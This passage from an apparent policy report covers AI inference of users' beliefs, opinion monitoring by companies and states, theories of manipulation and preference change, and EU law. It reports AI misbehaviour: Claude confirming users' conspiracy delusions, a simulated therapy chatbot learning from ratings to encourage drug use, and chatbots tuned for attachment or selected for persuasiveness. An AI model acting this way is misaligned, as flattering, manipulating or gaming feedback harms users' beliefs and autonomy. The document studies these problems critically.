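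Ratings like these probably overstate accuracy, because people tend to accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) instead used scripted users, whose politics the researchers already knew. Each user revealed a political identity while discussing a subject such as abortion, then asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the users' statements as signs of a wider political identity, not only as a position on that subject. This shows that assistants register what users openly tell them, which is a much easier task than the one Lee and colleagues set.

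Researchers have also tried to infer personality from people's existing chat histories. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, 2026) treats such inference as a privacy risk and estimates how the risk differs between types of conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce, for example, presumably reveals more than someone who only uses it to correct spreadsheets.

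AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants, reports that models can infer people's hidden traits. In conversation, a model can also ask questions and choose each one based on the last answer, whereas a program that searches old posts is limited to what people happened to write. In Park and colleagues' study, AI interviews considerably improved predictions of survey answers, which suggests that asking questions this way could help. But those participants knew they were being interviewed, and a chatbot that asked a customer about their life for two hours would arouse suspicion.

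### Probes that read the user

All these methods work from text. A company that runs its own model can also use the model's activations to read what it has inferred about a user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, a chat program that does this with probes. As the user chats, a panel shows them the model's current estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%.

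The user can correct the estimates. Clicking an arrow can set the gender to "male" with full confidence, and the program then steers the chatbot to rewrite its answer for a man. People can therefore find out whether the chatbot has been giving them different advice because of its assumptions about them.

If the company hid the panel, it would be using the same probes to monitor users without their knowledge, and it could use the controls to change what the chatbot assumes about them. Training a chatbot to refuse to guess users' politics probably wouldn't prevent this, because a probe reads activations from before the reply and doesn't need the chatbot to answer.

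Of the inference methods described here, probes are the clearest example of an alignment technique applied to people, because researchers developed them to find out what a model represents. It is less clear whether they have an advantage over asking a language model to read the transcript. A probe takes almost no compute to run on every message, but someone first has to collect examples with known answers and train it for each trait. The four traits TalkTuner infers are also demographic, and demographics predicted people's opinions only weakly in Park and colleagues' surveys.

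### Monitoring to protect users

In the largest published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users, they looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Opus then wrote descriptions of the behaviour, which the researchers grouped using Clio's method. Severe "reality distortion potential", which includes confirming a user's delusions or supplying invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At 100 million conversations a day,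 that rate would mean about 76,000 cases a day.

In the worst cases, users believed they were the target of a conspiracy and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Claude invented facts less often than it agreed too readily with what users already believed or sounded certain about things nobody could know. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

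The base-rate problem applies to these figures too. The pipeline labeled only 0.076% of conversations severe, so its false-alarm rate must be far below the 5% in the example. But a false-alarm rate of 0.076% would be enough to account for every case. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a moderate case that the model rates as severe counts as a success. The 0.076% figure is a reasonable guide to how rare such conversations are, but the true rate could be several times lower. It could also be somewhat higher, since the first step discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

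"Potential" also means only that the conversation could mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures underestimates, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never come back to say so.

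In data from Claude's feedback buttons, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. Williams and colleagues had to simulate users who rewarded harmful replies, but these ratings are evidence that some real users reward replies that may harm them. The share of such conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed.

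### What kept the study from identifying people

Sharma and colleagues looked at summaries of groups of conversations and didn't view any user's data without permission. Clio instructs a model to describe each conversation without personal details, drops groups with too few conversations or users, and uses another model to check the summaries for identifying information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical chats and a local copy of Clio to show that a deliberate attack can get past these protections, although outside testers engaged by Anthropic couldn't identify any users.

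These measures limit what analysts see but not what the classifier can do, and Anthropic still holds the conversations. The classifier also rated how vulnerable each user seemed and how attached to Claude or dependent on it they were. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. A company that kept these ratings with users' names would have a list of the people who are probably easiest to exploit. It could also use the list to offer them help, so the pipeline alone doesn't determine whether monitoring protects or harms people.

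Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as distorted. The schema gives belief in a "government plot" as an example of a delusion, and that label will usually be right. But a government that regarded accusations of corruption as delusions could use the same schema with different examples.

### Opinion monitoring in China

OpenAI monitors how people use ChatGPT and has repeatedly found users trying to build monitoring tools with it. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, probably in China, whose users had written sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for discussion of protests in Western countries and report to Chinese security services. They had also used ChatGPT to debug code that seemed to be for the tool. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that another user had asked for promotional material and plans for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, Reddit and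 other sites for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Someone else had asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk.

The requests are well established, because OpenAI had the chats. The claims about customers come from the users, who had reasons to exaggerate in a sales pitch, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any agency was using the tools. Its investigators believed the tool in the February report ran on Meta's Llama, a model anyone can download, so banning the accounts wouldn't have switched it off. The users had ChatGPT help with writing and programming, and nothing OpenAI described involves an alignment method.

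In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found about 133,000 pieces of Chinese text in an unsecured database on a Baidu server, along with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive content. The instructions gave the highest priority to subjects that can lead to protests, such as pollution, financial fraud and labour disputes. They also covered political satire and Taiwan. One text was a complaint about police officers extorting money from businesspeople.

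The newest entries in the leaked dataset were only a few months old. Its stated purpose was "public opinion work", a phrase that usually refers to censorship and propaganda by the Chinese state, but its owner is unknown, and the leak doesn't establish that the system ever removed a post. The system classified content using a general language model with written instructions. TechCrunch noted that the same material could also help tighten the censorship of Chinese chatbots, in which case one set of labels would serve both to monitor citizens and to align a model.

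In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an account of documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. According to the documents, the company not only collects social media data and builds profiles of individuals but also writes messages to suit them, with the help of a model from DeepSeek. GoLaxy had files on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The documents also describe work aimed at public opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

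GoLaxy denied running a network of fake accounts or profiling people psychologically, and said its products relied mainly on open data. The documents are good evidence of what the company planned or wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what it did, and they don't show that anyone changed their mind. If the system works as described, it combines observation, prediction and intervention, as an alignment loop does. But the published accounts describe a general language model, not one trained on whether its targets were persuaded. The profiles may also add little, since personalisation barely helped in the British political study.

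### Visa holders in the United States

In March 2025 Axios, citing State Department officials, reported that the department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. The government has openly revoked students' visas over their political activity, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that month that there had been at least 300 revocations. AI's contribution to these revocations is much less certain. Axios did not name the model or give its error rate.

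At a federal trial that July, a senior Homeland Security official described a process that involved more human work. The official said a team of analysts had gone through about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel and Jews. The team wrote reports on 100 to 200 of them. Starting from such a list partly avoids the base-rate problem, because people on it are more likely than a random student to hold the views in question, but the search then depends on the judgment of whoever compiled the list.

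If there were no list and one student in 1,000 held the view, a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier example would flag about 48 people correctly and 2,500 wrongly in a review of 50,000 accounts. These figures assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a correct flag. But a slogan at a protest can express support for Hamas or sympathy for civilians in Gaza, and whoever writes the classifier's instructions decides how to interpret it. Based on the public evidence, the government used general text analysis and no alignment method.

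### Monitoring at work

Employers can monitor their staff's opinions more easily because they own the systems their staff write on. CNBC reported in February 2024 on Aware, an American company whose software analyses messages in workplace chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware said it held up to 20 billion messages from more than three million employees, and that its clients included Walmart, Starbucks and Chevron. Clients could use the software to see how staff of a certain age or in a certain region were reacting to a new company policy.

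Delta Air Lines told CNBC that it used Aware's software to follow trends and sentiment, but AstraZeneca said it used only a separate product for searching records in legal cases and investigations. So being on Aware's client list doesn't mean a company monitors its employees' opinions. Aware said its sentiment analysis didn't identify individuals, although the search product could.

Reporting only the average protects people less when the group is small. In a department of eight, a manager who sees the average mood drop after a meeting can often guess who was angry, partly because the manager has information that the software doesn't have, such as who was at the meeting. Clio drops small clusters because people in them are easier to identify.

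Aware trained its own classifiers on messages from its clients' employees, so this too was ordinary machine learning. With a modern language model, an employer could ask about anything, including who sympathises with a union, without training a classifier. Employees who know or suspect this can move the conversation to their own phones. The employer would then be measuring the opinions people are willing to express at work, and the more it punished dissent, the less those would resemble what employees think.

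## When changing someone's preferences is illegitimate

A developer who trains a model to satisfy people's preferences usually treats those preferences as fixed. If the model can change people, it can also succeed by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a developer who checks only whether expressed preferences are satisfied cannot tell a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

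*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel fine about it, though her earlier self would have been horrified. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should have served her earlier or later preferences.

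### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the system observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward R, and it learns to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ_t, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person:

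$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can get different scores from different versions of the same person. A developer who wants a single total over H steps must decide whose scores to add up. If R_θ(t) is the score that state θ gives to what happens at step t, three options are

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(t),\qquad U_{\text{current}}=\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(t),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t} R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

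In this model, the system influences a person if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This influence can be good or bad.

### News and gossip

Suppose a feed shows a reader one item on each of two days. News is always worth 1 to the reader. Gossip is worth 0 to the reader as they are now, but seeing it once changes them so that it is worth 3.

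| Day 1, day 2 | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, news | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| News, gossip | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gossip, news | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gossip, gossip | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The feed should show only news according to the reader's initial preferences, but only gossip according to current or final preferences. Gossip would be the better choice under final preferences even if the feed ran for only one day, because the changed reader looks back and gives it a 3. Under current preferences, gossip is better only because the gain on the second day outweighs the loss on the first. The current-preferences column also adds scores from two versions of the reader, which assumes that both use the same scale.

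Initial preferences don't always seem to be the right standard. If we replace gossip with jazz, which many people have to hear before they like it, the numbers stay the same, but never playing any in the feed seems too cautious.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme pair of cases. Bob gives conspiracy content a score of −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who gives it 100. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. The two cases have the same scores and the same rules for how preferences change, so a formula that uses only this information can't justify both protecting Bob and nudging Diana.

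### Eight standards and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, each of which goes wrong somewhere.

| Standard | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Current preferences | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial preferences | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
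| Current preferences, with no influence allowed | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| The next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| No version of the person may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

A recommender system that learns from clicks uses current preferences, since each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

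Using someone's initial preferences as the standard causes problems if the developer measures them at a bad time. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, then by that standard the system should keep him one, and should win him back if he starts to doubt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar problem across a population, in which systems tied to people's past preferences become steadily more out of date. Initial preferences can also justify changing someone against their later interests. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

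A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to run slow campaigns of influence, but it still has an incentive to use clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But longer horizons make other kinds of influence worthwhile. In Bob's example, leaving him alone scores 10 a step by his original preferences. Converting him, scored by his preferences at each step, gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each step after that. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 against 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps it totals 100 against 30.

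The last standard in the table is the paper's own proposal, and it allows influence that every possible version of the person would accept. In the gossip example, what it allows depends on what the reader would do without the feed. If they would read news on both days anyway, every plan with gossip makes the original reader worse off, so only news is allowed. If they would otherwise read nothing and score 0, all four plans are acceptable. News twice and gossip twice then both remain candidates for the best plan, because the original reader prefers the first and the changed reader prefers the second. For Bob and Diana, the standard permits only inaction, which protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch.

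Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without one. People usually know how a change came about, which these formulas leave out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow changes that reflect well-formed preferences and perhaps ignore those that arise when someone hasn't deliberated over all the information. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering records what someone ranks higher but not why, so even a society's rejection of slavery would look like an arbitrary shift in taste. They want developers to use "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons as well as their rankings, though they concede this work is still mostly theoretical.

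### What makes influence manipulative

Theories of manipulation try to identify the bad ways of changing someone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) organises these theories around incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. On one definition, it has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) includes intent in order to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidents, such as a model producing a manipulative reply at random. But neither property distinguishes manipulation from teaching. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and needs one to be useful.

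Covertness seems a more promising criterion for illegitimacy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people cannot weigh up or resist because they don't know it is there. They say that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be open. In one example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why, but still begins to doubt her plans not to have children. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would say that people who see an influence and don't assent to it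 are coerced, not manipulated, but "coercion" is an odd word for an advert that someone can scroll past. Klenk also objects that if noticing the influence were enough to stop it being manipulation, whether the manipulator had done wrong would depend on the victim's alertness. Governments might then try to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

Other accounts focus on how the influence works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making. Manipulation may bypass a person's reason by working outside their awareness, or counter it by stirring up emotions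 that they notice but that conflict with their better judgment. Rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to do so. The method may happen to reveal good reasons, but the manipulator would have used it even if it didn't.

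Harm alone is a poor test of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that honest persuasion can cause harm, for example if someone who doesn't know about a child's allergy persuades a carer to give the child a nutritious meal. Measuring harm also requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and deciding which changes are bad. Whether a recommender harmed someone by making them more left-wing, for example, is as much a political question as a technical one.

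### Three cases

The table applies these tests to a chatbot that truthfully debunks a conspiracy theory, an advert optimised for clicks, and a companion chatbot tuned to make users attached to it.

| Test | Debunking | Advert | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive or intent to influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden | Only if the chatbot conceals its aim | The aim is obvious, the optimisation isn't | The warmth is obvious, its purpose may not be |
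| Bypasses or counters reason | No | Depends on the wording | Probably |
| Careless about reasons | Depends on how the developer selects arguments | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful | Rarely | Usually very little | Little on average, perhaps a lot for a few people |

Meta's training rewarded clicks whether an advert gave shoppers a reason to buy or only made them curious. The process was therefore careless in Klenk's sense, even when the advert it produced was informative.

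Truthful debunking can be careless too. Suppose a developer generates 12 accurate replies and sends the one a reward model rates most persuasive, without checking whether it gives the best reasons. That reply could mislead the user with true statements (paltering), as when someone who wants to keep a friend from flying talks only about recent crashes. A user who reads one reply can't tell how the developer chose it, so an auditor would need to see the selection rule as well as the transcripts.

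AI companions are the hardest case for tests that judge a preference change by whether it harms people or whether they approve of it. In the month-long steering trial, users liked the warmer chatbots and showed no harm on average, yet the warmth shifted their beliefs about AI consciousness without any argument. A company that increased warmth because it kept people coming back would be exploiting these reactions. The same warmth would be much easier to defend if the user had asked for it and could turn it off.

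Klenk's test handles these cases best because it depends on how the operator chose the influence, which matters even when the words are true and the harm is small. The test counts a great deal as manipulation, including parents coaxing small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. Many philosophers instead treat manipulation as wrong in itself, though other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong. On either view, manipulation can sometimes be justified.

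### The case for influencing people deliberately

Some services exist to change people. A therapy chatbot has failed if it leaves a patient's habits of thought unchanged, and so has a tutor whose pupils never come to care about the subject. El-Sayed and colleagues note that persuasion is in wide demand in coaching and weight management. Graphic warnings about smoking may tell smokers nothing new and work mainly on their emotions, but they don't clearly count as manipulation.

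Defenders of nudging add that influence is often unavoidable. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or significantly changing people's incentives. For example, making everyone an organ donor unless they object greatly increases registrations because people tend to stay with the default. Critics object that this bypasses deliberation even if the result is good. But a form that makes nobody a donor unless they sign up relies on the same inertia, and the government has to choose one of them. A social media feed likewise has to put something first. The defenders' argument is a good reply to anyone who demands no influence at all, but it doesn't justify searching through thousands of versions for the one that influences people most.

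Carroll, Foote and colleagues discuss two tests from the literature on nudging for when changing someone's preferences is acceptable. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Gossip twice passes this test, because the changed reader scores it 6 and news only 2. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of anything, so he requires approval both before and after the nudge. Gossip twice fails his test, because the original reader scores it 0.

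Pettigrew, however, lets people take their other selves' preferences into account. If the original reader gave the changed reader's scores a weight of w and their own a weight of 1 − w, gossip twice would be worth 6w and news twice would be worth 2, so they would agree to the gossip if w were more than a third. Someone might reasonably give that much weight to a future self who loves jazz, but none to one who has become a conspiracy theorist.

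### Consent, transparency, reversibility and who chooses

Pettigrew's test comes close to requiring consent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Consent can be difficult to apply over time, as Alice's case shows. If her assistant obeys as soon as she asks for fast food, her original instruction was pointless, but if it never obeys, she has lost control of it. A waiting period that she agreed to in advance would be one compromise.

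People can't consent to influence they don't know about, so consent requires transparency. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that discloses manipulation during a chatbot conversation, and measures changes in belief to test whether disclosure helps. Disclosure gives people a chance to leave, but it may not be enough, since telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

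Reversibility is harder to provide for people than for models, because people keep their memories and habits. A changed person may also not want to change back. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his never choosing to reverse the change is no evidence that the influence was legitimate. It would be safer to limit the influence from the start, for example by agreeing on a fixed number of therapy sessions and a final review by someone other than the therapist.

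Legitimacy also depends on who chooses the goal. A patient can help set the goal of therapy, and voters can remove a government whose health campaigns they dislike. The company usually chooses the goal of an advert or a companion chatbot, and it may profit from ignoring a user's wish to spend less time online. Letting users choose is better but not always sufficient, because an operator may have good reason to refuse someone who wants help becoming more dependent or more extreme.

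Debunking by a chatbot is an awkward case because a committed believer may not have chosen the intended change and might refuse it if asked. The best defence is that the chatbot gives honest reasons, says what it is trying to do, and lets the believer reject the argument or end the conversation.

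## Laws that restrict manipulation and the monitoring of beliefs

Lawmakers have mostly avoided deciding which changes to someone's preferences are legitimate. Instead, they restrict influence that does serious harm, or limit what organisations may do with certain data about people. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by AI, but the ban applies only above a level of harm that a change of opinion rarely causes. The Act's bans on inferring what people feel or believe apply mainly to data from the body, such as faces and voices, while most tools for monitoring opinions analyse text.

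### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that have been illegal across the EU since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans supplying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets this ban, but they don't bind the courts.

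Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, for instance by exploiting cognitive biases, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. A therapy chatbot that learned from users' ratings to encourage drug use, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, could therefore be illegal even if its developer only wanted to satisfy users. The ban doesn't apply if the behaviour is incidental and the developer has taken suitable precautions.

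Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows much of this test from EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead people through its presentation. A chatbot that misleads people with true statements could therefore still meet the test. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that a system targets. If the system adapts to each person, they can consider particular individuals instead, which would matter if a chatbot exploited 2% of its users and gave the rest sound advice.

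Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm to society can add to these, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. A chatbot that moved ten million voters by one point could change the result of an election without significantly harming any of them.

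The harm condition also permits some hidden influence. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so they would presumably still call this manipulation.

The ban also doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as giving people relevant and accurate information, explaining what the system is for, and leaving them free to decide. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself, but the Commission counts it as manipulation when a seller secretly reads customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

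Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but still has to show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Examples in the guidelines include a toy that rewards children for completing increasingly risky challenges and adverts for predatory loans aimed at people in poor postcodes. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely, so regulators would have to use the general ban on manipulation against a chatbot that exploits lonely adults.

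### Inferring emotions and beliefs

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, race, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data includes faces, voices, ways of walking and typing rhythm. This rule would ban software that guessed people's politics from their profile photographs, but it wouldn't stop anyone from guessing their politics from their posts, as Lee and colleagues did.

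The emotion ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits it to systems that use such data, to make it consistent with the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. On this reading, an employer may not use AI to detect anger from the way someone types, but the ban doesn't cover detecting it from the words. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, applies the same limit in its public leaflet *Forbudt brug af AI*.

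Italy's data protection authority has been less willing to exempt text. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), it formally warned Myndoor, a company whose software estimates employees' stress from the messages they send in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employees choose whether to use the software, and their employer could request a weekly report on the group's stress if at least ten people were using it. Only one company had received a report, and the authority found no sign that it could identify anyone. According to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026), this is why there was no fine. But the authority thought other employers might be able to identify employees from the figures, and told Myndoor to keep such information from them.

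The authority based its warning mainly on data protection and employment law. It also cited the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, even though the Commission's guidelines exclude text from that ban. Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, which it cited too, forbids employers to investigate workers' political, religious or union opinions, so it covers the monitoring of opinions in text more directly than the AI Act does.

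Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans social scoring, whether or not it uses biometric data. The ban covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time from their social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A housing office that turned people away because software had rated their posts as disloyal could break this rule. A ministry that used the same software to measure a region's average opinion of a tax probably would not.

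### Exemptions, amendments and enforcement

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so a private company working for an intelligence agency can be exempt, while police work is normally covered. The European Commission quotes the EU's Court of Justice, which says national security includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political or social structures. A government might describe a search for dissidents in those terms. But the Court has also held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so such a claim can be challenged.

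Research is also exempt, so scientists may study how people react to subliminal or deceptive AI, and developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before a product reaches the market. Testing a future product in real-world conditions is not exempt. The persuasion experiments described earlier could therefore qualify for the exemption more easily than a company's test of a persuasive chatbot on its customers.

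The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to prohibit AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that both prohibitions took effect on 2 December. A provider can break these rules if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and its safeguards are inadequate. Nobody has to prove significant harm in each case. Lawmakers would find it harder to write a similar rule for manipulation, because a regulator can often recognise a banned image by looking at it, but whether a persuasive reply is manipulative may depend on how the developer selected it.

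*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, explains that they did not roll back any rules already in force but delayed those for high-risk systems. For a list of sensitive uses, the delay is 16 months, to December 2027. The list includes AI intended to influence how people vote, emotion recognition outside the banned settings, and AI that monitors workers' behaviour. Providers may still sell these systems, but they will have to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight.

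A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Publicly known enforcement has been much more modest. The warning to Myndoor carried no fine. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

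### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for the models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act.

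Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the code requires signatories to assess in every case. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition fits the report's subject better than Article 5 does, because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour and doesn't require harm to any particular person. But the code mainly prescribes a process and sets no numerical limit on opinion change. A developer has to evaluate the risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and reduce it if it exceeds that level.

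These duties also do not cover small models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the British political study, the model that gained most from a reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has also added 38 people to its AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Incidents at AI laboratories led to the first test of these rules (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

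### Data protection and political advertising

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some monitoring of beliefs through text. Article 9 forbids organisations from processing personal data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that this also covers data that reveals such things only indirectly. Article 9 therefore probably applies to a classifier that infers someone's political party from comments about cars and pop music.

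The main exceptions are explicit consent and information that a person has "manifestly made public". Writing "I vote Green" on a public page meets the second exception, but it is much harder to argue that someone who posts recipes has made public the politics a model infers from them. The GDPR doesn't apply to national security or to anonymous aggregate data. A separate directive lets the police process data about beliefs only when strictly necessary.

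Political advertisers face stricter limits under an EU regulation that has applied since October 2025. They may not target online adverts by profiling people's beliefs. They may use other personal data only if they collected it from the person and the person explicitly consented. They must also disclose how they target people and whether they use AI. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU instead of adapting to the rules. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's replies count as political advertising when no campaign has paid for them.

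### Freedom of thought

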